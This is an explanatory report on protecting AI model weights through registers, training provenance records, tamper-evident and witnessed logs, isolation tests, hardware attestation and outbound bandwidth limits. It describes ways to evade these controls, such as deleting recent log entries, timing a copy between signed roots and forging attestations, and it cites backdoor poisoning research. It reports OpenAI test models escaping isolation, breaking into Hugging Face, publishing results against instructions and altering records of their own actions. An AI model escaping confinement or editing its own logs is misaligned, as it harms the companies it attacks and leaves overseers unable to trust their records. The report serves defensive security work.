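RAND recommends a central inventory of production models, meaning those in regular use. This is too narrow for establishing who controls the weights, because a research checkpoint saved a day before training ends may be almost as capable as the released model. A team that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes during a 90-day run produces 4,320 of them. Deleting most of them promptly keeps the inventory manageable and leaves less to steal. RAND's advice to keep weights on secure servers and off local devices has the same benefits.

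The register should also include modified versions of a model. An engineer can compress a model from 16 bits per weight to 4, which shrinks a 2-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes and often preserves most of the model's abilities. The new file has a different hash, so only the register connects it to the original.

A thief will not register a stolen copy, but a scan of the company's storage can find very large files that aren't in the register. Such a file means someone has either made a mistake or taken a copy. Scans for known hashes are easy to evade, because re-encrypting or splitting a file changes its hash.

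Once a copy of a model leaves the company, the register can list only its last known holder, such as the contractor that received a Claude Gov model.

### Records of how a model was trained

Some insiders damage a model instead of copying it. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research project's training jobs. Posts online had claimed that the interference affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called such claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with code because he was unhappy with how his team shared resources. ByteDance did not publish the records behind the accusation, so outsiders can't judge how well it identified the person responsible.

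Sabotage on a shared cluster is difficult to trace with a scheduler log. Many jobs load the same code libraries and checkpoint files, so anyone who can edit those files can spoil a colleague's run. The scheduler log shows who started the damaged job, which in this case is the victim. To find the saboteur, an investigator needs a record of every change to the shared files and the hash of the code each job loaded.

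Crude damage to the weights is fairly easy to notice. Developers routinely save snapshots during training and measure the model's error at each one, so a sudden jump stands out, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Poisoned training data is much harder to spot. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A list of the training files would not have shown that those documents were malicious, but once someone identifies them, such a list shows which models were trained on them.

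A provenance record for training is a signed statement of what went into a run and what came out. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that produces one automatically. The user uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings, but cannot run any code on the training machine. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the software it used. It then signs a list of hashes of all inputs and outputs, so others can later check a model or dataset against the record.

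The platform writes the record, which matters because a developer who fills in a form about their own model can enter whatever they like. Producing a record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, for training runs that lasted between 13 and 231 seconds. This was about 3 percent of the training time for the shortest runs and 0.2 percent for the longest.

Those figures can't simply be scaled up to a frontier model. Vandendriessche and colleagues lengthened the runs by repeating the training more times, not by using a larger dataset, which would have increased the amount of data to hash. Fifteen trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at 4 bytes each come to 60 terabytes. One machine hashing 2 gigabytes a second would need more than eight hours, but 100 machines sharing the work would need only five minutes. The overhead would probably still be small compared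 with a training run of several months.

The restriction on code is a greater obstacle. The platform supports only a few standard kinds of training, but researchers at frontier developers constantly rewrite their training software. If they could run their own code on the platform, that code could interfere with the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that secure hardware might eventually let researchers run their own code while keeping the record reliable, but they note that such hardware has a history of flaws. The platform would also sign an accurate record of a model trained on poisoned data, because it doesn't check what the data contains.

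*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) raises a more basic objection. With ordinary software, a skeptic can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare the hashes. This fails for trained models because nobody can reproduce a large run bit for bit. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations matters. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of chips working in parallel add numbers in a slightly different order on each run, and the differences accumulate. A hash therefore identifies the model that came out of a run but can't confirm that the run followed the recorded procedure, so an outsider has to trust whoever observed the training.

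They also argue that existing record formats can't represent the ancestry of a typical AI model, which may combine several earlier models from different organizations. AIBoMGen uses one of these formats, in-toto, but largely avoids the problem by covering a single training step. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking records into a full history for later work.

An outsider could rely less on the observer if the developer saved the complete state of the training run at every step. The outsider could then repeat any step and check that the result was close enough to the next saved state. But saving every state would take a lot of storage. A common training method stores each weight in 2 bytes, plus a more precise copy and two running averages at 4 bytes each. That is 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a model with one trillion weights. Saving this at each of 100,000 steps would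 take 1.4 million terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage alone would cost $28 million a month.

Saving the full training state every 30 minutes for 90 days would take about 60,000 terabytes and cost $1.2 million a month, which the largest companies could afford. A hash of the state at each of the 100,000 steps would take only 3.2 megabytes in total, but computing the hashes would slow training. If 1,000 machines each hashed their share of the state at 2 gigabytes a second, each step would take 7 seconds longer, a 9 percent delay in a 90-day run with steps of about 78 seconds. A more practical scheme is to save the full state occasionally and record the order of the training data in between, so that an auditor can rerun a randomly chosen stretch of training.

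### What the law and official guidance require

No law described here specifies which fields an access log for model weights must contain. The closest is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The act separately requires automatic logs, kept for at least six months, for high-risk uses such as hiring software, but those logs cover how the system operates, not who can read its weights.

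The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. Its security measures for unreleased models include an internal registry of all devices and locations where the weights are stored, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and a review at least every six months of which people and programs may access the weights. A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

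California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The law still lets developers decide what to log. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law.

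The rules on reporting incidents also differ. Signatories of the EU code must report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a California company's most capable model and no death or injury resulted, the company would have no duty under this provision to report it.

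All three sets of rules cover models that only a company's own staff can use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that developers must plan for the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The paper proposes a common format for these reports, in which details about insider threats would go mainly to regulators in confidence. Confidentiality protects the security measures, but the public would have to trust the regulators to read the evidence critically.

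The most detailed guidance is voluntary. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders. They address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and are designed so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's main security catalog, which includes a family of rules on audit records. These rules cover which events to log, what entries must contain, clocks, storage space, retention and what to do when logging fails. A developer that follows these rules would avoid many of the gaps described above, but would still have to decide for itself to log checkpoint reads.

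### What companies say they log

The Future of Life Institute asked companies which safeguards they require when many of their own teams use a frontier model. One option was to log all inputs and outputs and keep them for at least 30 days. The Chinese company Z.ai selected this option and said it also analyzes all internal use for abnormal activity. OpenAI cited its monitoring of internal coding agents, in which a second model reviews an agent's full conversations and tool use. Anthropic answered that its safeguards depend on the product, the type of harm and the use, so it is unclear whether it logs everything. The institute found no public plan for monitoring internal use at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

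These are the companies' own descriptions. The question concerned prompts and answers, so even a clear yes would not show who can copy the weights. Thirty days is also short compared with how long a theft can go unnoticed. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first upload, and Microsoft had no logs of a theft that probably took place about two years before anyone noticed it.

Anthropic has a more ambitious goal, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It intends to collect logs of all critical AI development activities in one place and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by people or models. But the Future of Life Institute notes that stricter measures, such as enforcing usage rules against employees, including the chief executive, appear only in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's safety framework gives a similar log as an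 example of a possible safeguard, but adds that the record of its agents' actions would be kept in a database that nobody can edit.

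## Making a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

Suppose Dana, who lowered the approval requirement for an hour, also administers the server that stores the approval log. At 03:05 she deletes the entries for the rule change and her own approval, then renumbers the later entries so the log shows no sign of either. Ordinary permissions don't prevent this, because an administrator who can repair a damaged log can also edit it.

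### Moving the log out of reach

The simplest defense is to send each entry immediately to a second machine that other people run. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted machine would alone solve the problem of later editing. Dana could still change her own copy, but it would no longer match the second machine's copy. The approval server should have permission to add entries to the second machine but not to change or delete them. The two machines also need separate administrators and logins.

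Log entries are vulnerable until they leave the machine that recorded them. Logging software on Linux servers commonly puts events in a queue and writes them out a moment later. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that an intruder who gains administrator powers quickly enough can edit the queue and remove the record of the break-in. Their system, Nitro, computes a tag for each event inside the core of the operating system as the event happens, so later changes can be detected. Under heavy load, Nitro recorded almost every event, while the other systems they tested missed between 31 and 98 percent, so an intruder might be able to hide from those systems by keeping a machine busy.

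Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey note that prevention requires a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker through his laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to one of them to keep a record that the hacker couldn't erase. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once drives for training data, and the same drives suit logs. Cloud companies sell a software equivalent, a retention lock that even the customer's own administrators can't shorten, but the lock works only if the cloud company enforces it.

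### Chains and disappearing keys

In a hash chain, each entry carries a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash. A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 5, 8 and 2 produce the hashes 05, 43 and 03. If someone changes the 8 to a 9, the last two hashes become 44 and 10. A forger could restore the final 03 here by changing the third entry to 95, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change for SHA-256, a standard hash function.

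In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Someone who controls the whole file can still change an entry and recompute every later hash. A log of 48 million entries at 1 kilobyte each is 48 gigabytes, which takes 24 seconds to hash at 2 gigabytes a second. The chain exposes the change only if someone else already holds a recent hash, which takes up just 32 bytes and is enough to check every earlier entry.

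Schneier and Kelsey added secret keys that the server erases as it uses them. The server and a trusted machine start with the same key. For each entry, the server uses the current key to compute a tag on the latest hash in the chain. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first and check all the tags. An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds key 1,001 and can write false entries from then on. But the hash can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover key 1,000 or forge the tags on earlier entries. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward security, and Bellare and Yee (2001) also applied it to access logs.

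The method protects the log much better from outsiders than from Dana. She was an administrator before entry 1, so she could have copied the first key and derived all the others. To protect it from her, the company would have to create and keep the keys in hardware that she doesn't control.

An intruder can also delete the end of the log. If entries 991 to 1,000 record the break-in, the intruder can remove them, and entry 990 will still have a valid tag. The log then ends at entry 990, because the intruder can't write a new entry 991 without its key. A real crash can look the same, since it also destroys the newest entries and can leave the stored keys inconsistent. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes how an intruder can exploit this. One earlier defense encrypts the entries and stores them in a scrambled order, so that the intruder can't tell which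 are newest. Nitro instead keeps one tag for the whole log and replaces that tag whenever an entry is added. It encrypts the older tags it saves, because otherwise an intruder could restore one and delete every entry added after it.

### Proving one entry among a billion

Hash chains are slow to check. To show that one entry belongs to a chain, the log's operator has to supply a hash for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put this at 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million. Their prototype needed only 3 kilobytes because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree. For a log of eight entries, the tree looks like this:

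```
                    root
              /              \
          1–4                  5–8
         /    \               /    \
      1–2      3–4         5–6      7–8
      / \      / \         / \      / \
     1   2    3   4       5   6    7   8
```

Each single number stands for the hash of that entry, and each range stands for the hash of the two hashes below it, so the root depends on all eight entries.

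Suppose entry 3 records Maya's copy of the checkpoint, and an auditor has that entry and the root. The operator supplies hashes 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with hash 4 to get 3–4, combines that with 1–2 to get 1–4, and combines that with 5–8. If the final hash matches the root the auditor already had, the log contains entry 3 in exactly this form. The auditor learns nothing about what the other seven entries contain.

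A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root is the hash of 1–4 and 5–6. The operator now supplies 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor uses 1–4 and 5–6 to recompute the old root, then combines 5–6 with 7–8 to get 5–8, and 1–4 with 5–8 to get the new root. Both roots are computed from the same hashes for the first six entries, so nobody has changed those entries. If Dana had altered entry 3 in the meantime, 1–4 would be different, and she couldn't find three hashes that produce both roots.

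*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines a tree in which the software adds one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without this difference, a forger could present a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to a proof. Because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion, proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. With a hash chain of the same length, the proof would take 16 gigabytes on average. Proving that entries have only been added to the log takes at most 31 hashes. Building the tree also takes little computation. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, so it could process the 500,000 daily reads of a model by 500 servers in under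 five minutes.

### Different histories for different readers

Neither proof reveals whether the operator has given different people different roots. A company could show its own security team a tree that includes a secret use of a model, and show a regulator another tree that omits it. Each tree would grow correctly, so both readers would receive valid proofs for years. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to trust each log's operator unless some other mechanism compares what different people see.

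A witness is an outside organization that keeps a record of the last root it signed for a log. It signs a new root only if the operator proves that entries have been added to the log without changing earlier ones. Witnesses can coordinate to establish that everyone sees the same history, according to transparency.dev, a project that develops such logs. Readers then reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

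The protection witnesses provide depends on how many signatures readers require. With five witnesses and a requirement of two, the company can have one pair sign the regulator's tree and another pair sign the security team's, without any witness cheating. With a requirement of three, the two groups must share at least one witness, and that witness would have to sign two contradictory roots. In general, if readers require k signatures from n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must cheat for both trees to pass. Anyone who obtained both roots could use the signatures to prove who had cheated.

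Witnessing takes little work because a witness doesn't read the entries. *Certificate Transparency*, by the Swiss network operator IPng, reports a test of one of its witnesses with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. But in mid-2026 IPng was still building its witness for serious use, and Google's development witnesses carry a warning not to rely on them. An AI developer would probably have to recruit some of its own witnesses, such as a university, an accounting firm or a rival laboratory.

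### Logs of certificates and software

The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. Any certificate authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless or hacked authority could help an impostor pose as a bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested.

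Chrome enforces this by rejecting certificates that arrive without signed receipts from logs. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. At least two organizations must run those logs, so a single dishonest operator can't hide a certificate. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, Chrome also gave certificate authorities until June 15, 2026, to start logging every certificate they issue.

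In the original 2013 design, a receipt was only a promise to add the certificate to the log, usually within 24 hours. Operators of several important logs broke that promise. The logs were also expensive. According to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was paying nearly seven figures a year because its logs ran on large databases that had to answer each query separately. The new design stores the tree as fixed files of 256 hashes or certificates each, which are cheap to store and copy. The operator issues a receipt only once the certificate is in the tree. Let's Encrypt now runs only logs of the new type.

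Similarly, a developer could set the hardware that holds the decryption key to unlock the weights only after it receives proof that the request is in the log. If the hardware instead accepted a promise to log the request within 24 hours, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte weight file about 50 times before the entry was due.

Errors in these logs are hard to fix. In 2025 a software bug put incorrect data into two entries of one of IPng's certificate logs. Correcting them would have changed the root and contradicted the roots IPng had already signed, so IPng retired the log and planned a replacement. An access log will also contain mistakes, such as times from a slow clock. The operator should leave the wrong entry in place and add a later one that corrects it.

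The next design makes logging part of issuing a certificate. With Merkle Tree Certificates, an authority arranges a batch of certificates in a tree and signs the batch once, so a certificate outside the tree isn't valid. Independent organizations check the tree, much as witnesses do, according to Google's *What are Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs)?*. The main reason for the design is that signatures that resist quantum computers are large. A common one takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a signature widely used today, and sending several with every connection would slow the web down. Let's Encrypt aims to be ready to issue the new certificates in 2027.

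Sigstore, an open-source project, runs a similar log called Rekor for software signatures. Its second version also stores the tree as fixed files, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes how that version builds in witnesses. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says one of the company's projects uses the log so that nobody can hide a signature they have made. AI developers could use such a log when they sign releases. If serving machines refused any manifest that wasn't in the log, someone who stole the signing key would have to log a malicious release's manifest before the machines would accept it, and the developer could notice the entry.

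### Ledgers for checkpoints and answers

Vandendriessche and colleagues describe a similar ledger for AI models, called Atlas. It records training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests), and nobody can rewrite it. Atlas relies on a protected area in Intel processors and gives a model's users signed evidence of how the developer produced the model. The protection is strong if the hardware is sound, but developers can use Atlas only on machines that have such hardware.

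Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep a record of each training step, and a ledger could store the hashes of those records in a Merkle tree. For a run of 100,000 steps, 17 hashes (544 bytes) would prove that any one record is in the tree. Witnesses could sign each root during training without receiving any weights. The developer then couldn't replace a checkpoint after learning which part of the run an auditor wants to repeat.

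For inference, an entry could record the time, the account, the hashes of the model and its system prompt, and a hash of the user's prompt and the answer. A service that handles a billion requests a day would add about 11,600 entries a second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype reached 10,500 on one core when another machine made the signatures, so speed is not a serious obstacle. Privacy is harder, because anyone who sees the hash of a short prompt can hash likely prompts until one matches. The server should therefore add a long random number before hashing and keep that number secret.

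A dishonest server could run one model and record the hash of another. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose checking answers on a separate server, which estimates whether the claimed model would have produced them. The check allows for small differences in arithmetic between machines. They designed it to catch a hijacked server leaking weights, but an auditor could also use it on a random sample of ledger entries. It can't check requests missing from the ledger, so it would miss insiders who ran a copy of the model on an unmonitored machine.

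### False, missing and recent entries

A Merkle tree makes changes to an entry detectable, whether or not the entry was true when it was written. If Dana uses Tom's unlocked laptop to approve a request, the log will list Tom as the approver, and every proof will show that the entry hasn't been changed. Schneier and Kelsey similarly note that an attacker who controls a machine can make it log anything.

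The tree doesn't reveal missing events either. The operator numbers entries as they arrive, so an event that nobody submitted leaves no gap in the numbering. Auditors have to look for it in other records.

Recent entries can be altered or removed unnoticed until someone outside has a root that covers them. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes this limit for logs of AI agents. Its checkpoints (signed summaries of the log, not saved model weights) record how many entries the log contains. A log with fewer entries than its last checkpoint recorded fails the check, but anyone able to edit the log can remove entries added since that checkpoint without being detected.

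The storage system should therefore share roots at intervals shorter than the theft they are meant to expose. Suppose copying the weights takes 27 minutes. If the system sends a root to witnesses every ten minutes, at least two roots will cover the log entry for the start of the copy before the copy finishes. If it sends one every hour, a copy that starts at a random moment has a 55 percent chance of finishing before the next root, and a thief who knows the schedule can time the copy to do so. The thief could then delete the entry before the next root is sent, and the witnesses would not know it had existed.

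### A public log or outside witnesses

A company that wants outsiders to trust its log can publish the entries, or keep them private and give only the roots to witnesses.

| | Public log | Private log with outside witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who can detect a rewritten history | Anyone who kept an earlier root | The witnesses, and readers who check their signatures |
| Who can recognize a suspicious entry | Anyone who knows what should have happened | Only people the company allows to read the entries |
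| What outsiders learn | The content of every entry | The roots and the number of entries |
| What the company can still do | Leave events out | Leave events out, or refuse to produce entries |

Certificate Transparency benefits from being public because a bank, for example, can spot certificates it didn't request. Outsiders don't know whether an employee had a good reason to read a model checkpoint, so publishing the access log would expose very few false entries. Thieves could also use it to learn which accounts can read the weights, and competitors could see how fast training is going. A private log with outside witnesses is better for recording access to weights and computers. The witnesses can't judge the entries, but they prevent the company from rewriting them without being noticed after a dispute begins.

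In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the court had to rely on a declaration by an Anthropic executive. A witnessed log of Anthropic's connections to its customers' systems would have been useful because it could have shown that the company had not edited its records to suit the case, although the log could still have omitted some connections.

Releases and system prompts are better suited to a public log, since users can notice an unannounced version. If each serving machine attested to the prompt it had loaded, and users' software accepted only prompts in a public log, xAI could not secretly give some Grok users a different prompt from the published one. A developer that wants to keep its prompts confidential could publish only their hashes, which would still reveal each change.

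A developer can use someone else's public log or run its own, and Sigstore's software supports both. Sigstore aims to keep its public log available 99.5 percent of the time, which allows nearly 44 hours of downtime a year. That is tolerable for publishing releases, but a company that unlocks weights only after logging each request would probably want its own log, so that another organization's outage doesn't stop its work.

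A company may also have to delete old entries from a private log, for instance to protect employees' privacy. It can delete an entry's content and keep its hash, which leaves the tree intact. Crosby and Wallach also give a method for proving that a log's operator deleted only entries that an agreed rule allowed it to delete, such as badge records more than a year old.

The choice of witnesses matters more for a private log, because few other people see its roots. If the company selects all five and can replace them at will, it can choose three that will sign anything. A regulator or major customer could instead keep the list of witnesses and require notice before any change.

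## Checking that a system is isolated

A witnessed log can show that nobody rewrote the record of who read a weights file, but the file could still have been copied out by a route the log doesn't cover. To rule that out, a developer has to isolate the machines that hold the weights and then test the isolation.

The word "isolated" means little until someone specifies what must not cross the boundary. On a shared cluster there are at least four candidates, and each needs its own test. (A tenant is a customer or team that shares the machines with others.)

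| What must not cross | Example of a failure | A test |
|---|---|---|
| People | A contractor follows an employee through a secure door | Try the door with a canceled badge, then try to follow someone in |
| Commands | An administrator in another building restarts a server through its management console | Send a harmless command from outside |
| Weights | A server uploads a checkpoint to an outside storage service | Try to send out a worthless file of the same size |
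| Other tenants' jobs | Another customer's program reads data left in a chip's memory | Leave a known pattern in memory and look for it from another account |

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Department of War's network keeps Anthropic's commands from reaching Claude Gov, but that alone wouldn't stop the Department's own administrators from copying the weights.

### Why a setting is weaker than a test

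A system's settings record what an administrator asked for, but the system may not be isolated even when they are correct. Suppose the firewall on a training cluster refuses every connection to the internet, but the servers fetch software updates from an internal machine that is connected to the internet. A program on the cluster may still be able to get data out through the update machine. An auditor who only reads the firewall's configuration will miss this, but might find it by trying to send a file out.

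Tests cover only the routes the tester thinks of, and a transfer may fail because the testing program is broken rather than because the route is blocked. To guard against the second problem, the tester can first send a file between two machines that should be connected, then try the forbidden route, then repeat the permitted one. Workers who lock out electrical equipment check their voltage testers in the same way, on a known live source before and after the test.

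In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an unreleased model had got onto the internet and published test results against instructions, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

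OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in at Hugging Face. The main activity began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 AI agents took part and that agents had also worked to alter the records of their own actions.

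The agents had far more time and computing power than a security team usually spends looking for gaps in a boundary, and they were trying to score well on a test that may have been partly impossible. A developer could use the same persistence deliberately, by having models search for exits while staff watch and the surrounding network is physically disconnected. The delay is also a reason to test the alarms along with the barrier, since a planned escape attempt that succeeds and goes unnoticed for a week would show that both had failed.

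### Attestation, step by step

Network tests show what data can leave a machine but very little about the software running on it, which attestation checks. Suppose a company stores an encrypted checkpoint on a server in a rented data center and wants to decrypt it only if the server runs approved software. The company keeps the decryption key on a separate machine, called a key broker.

The broker first sends the server a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before. Without this challenge, an administrator at the data center could save a genuine attestation, install altered software and then send the saved attestation again.

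The server's processor then measures the server's software by hashing each piece before running it, starting with the firmware. It combines each hash with the previous result, much as in a hash chain. The final measurement depends on every piece and the order in which they ran, so changing one line of the operating system changes it.

Next, the processor signs the measurement and the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware. A certificate from the manufacturer links this key to a genuine processor. The signed statement also contains a transport key, a new public key whose secret half exists only inside the protected part of the server.

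The broker checks the signature and the certificate, and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked the certificate. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the transport key and sends it. The message can travel over the data center's network, but the data center's administrators can't read it.

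A system can pass attestation even if its approved software has a security flaw. The measurement also covers only the software as it started, so it may not change if an intruder exploits a flaw an hour later. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to keep verifying attestations while the machines run and to record the results in a tamper-evident log. Anyone who can edit the broker's list can approve a malicious program, so changes to the list need dual authorization.

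### A standard for weights on a customer's machines

In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells this kind of protected computing, published an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, where a contract is otherwise the developer's only protection. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine passes an attestation like the one above, and the developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

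The standard is still a developer preview. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that all 91 of the standard's public tests check the logic of the exchange using made-up certificates, and that they skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. A company that passes all 91 tests therefore knows that the code follows the protocol, but it still has to test the machines it plans to use.

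OPAQUE says it has done this itself on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers rented from Microsoft and Google. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which makes it easier for others to confirm that the program they download matches the published code.

The standard gives a great deal of power to whoever runs the broker. If Anthropic had delivered Claude Gov this way and kept the broker, it could have refused the key the next time the model started. That is close to the remote switch it told the courts it lacked. The Department would presumably have demanded to run the broker itself. It could then have approved any software it liked, and the standard would no longer have protected Anthropic's weights from the Department.

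### When the signature is forged

Attestation depends on the processor's signing key staying secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract such keys. They extracted keys from Intel machines whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date, and could then sign false statements that a program was running under hardware protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips by presenting another computer's result as their own. On recent AMD processors, they extracted a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine.

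The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. Hobbyists can therefore afford this kind of physical attack, although they still need physical access to the machine.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD also considers them out of scope and does not plan to provide mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Hacker News also reported that there was no evidence at the time of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory. The attack affects Nvidia's chips because their attestation relies on protected virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors, the researchers told SecurityWeek.

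The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company with guards and cameras, whose customers mainly fear a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator. It is a much bigger problem for the Weight Custody Manifest, because the standard protects the weights from the customer, who may own the building. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorized or had already been extracted by an attacker. OPAQUE acknowledges the research but doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

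Chuang and colleagues report that some services now accept only processors in known secure locations, or only individual processors from an approved list. This helps, but the evidence then depends on the people who can enter those locations, a dependence that attestation was supposed to avoid. An auditor who receives a valid attestation should therefore also ask for the server room's door records.

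### The SL5 draft and its Weight Enclaves

The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes that attackers will try everything, including physical access, bribery and tampered equipment. The assumed adversary is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features, so that a laboratory could later activate full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to.

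An SL5 laboratory would do its research on a network with no outside connection, though the network could join several sites through encrypted links. All of its equipment would be in windowless, shielded rooms without wireless devices, and people would enter through interlocking doors that prevent anyone from following them in.

Inside this network, the systems that handle weights directly would sit in smaller zones called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. Only tested and signed code may run there, so researchers can't write new code and run it immediately. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere on the network, under confinement, because nobody has fully reviewed their code.

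Signing each program isn't enough, because an intruder might combine approved operations to copy data out. The draft suggests having the chip's firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or permitting only larger blocks of code that someone has checked as a whole.

The draft also sets a higher standard for AI chips than today's products meet. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor, while the draft requires the AI chip to enforce it without relying on the rest of the server. Before accepting a delivery, a laboratory would test a sample of chips to verify that the server can't read their protected memory, that their attestations are valid and that they reject unsigned firmware. These tests would provide much better evidence than a data sheet, although a sample could miss a few altered chips.

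The laboratory's own security chief could certify its rooms, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such certification means much. They count a misaligned AI model (one pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) as an insider threat, but this version of their paper contains no measures specific to that threat. The events at OpenAI four months after publication make the need for such measures look more urgent.

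### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most distinctive feature of a Weight Enclave is a hardware limit on outgoing data. Even if every other defense fails and nobody notices, a thief still has to send the weights out over a low-bandwidth connection.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The last column of this table assumes that the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, or 250 gigabytes:

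| Outgoing limit | Full file, 1 terabyte | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

A laboratory should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest version of the model a thief would want, rather than the size of the original file.

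Splitting the file into pieces helps a thief avoid alarms triggered by large transfers, but it doesn't reduce the total time if all the pieces go through the same limited connection. The limit has to apply to the enclave's whole boundary, because a thief with access to ten connections, each limited to 1 megabit per second, can use them all at once and finish in 9.3 days, or 2.3 days with compression. A thief who wants to stay hidden in ordinary traffic can use only part of the capacity. At 1 percent of a 1-megabit-per-second limit, the full file would take about 25 years.

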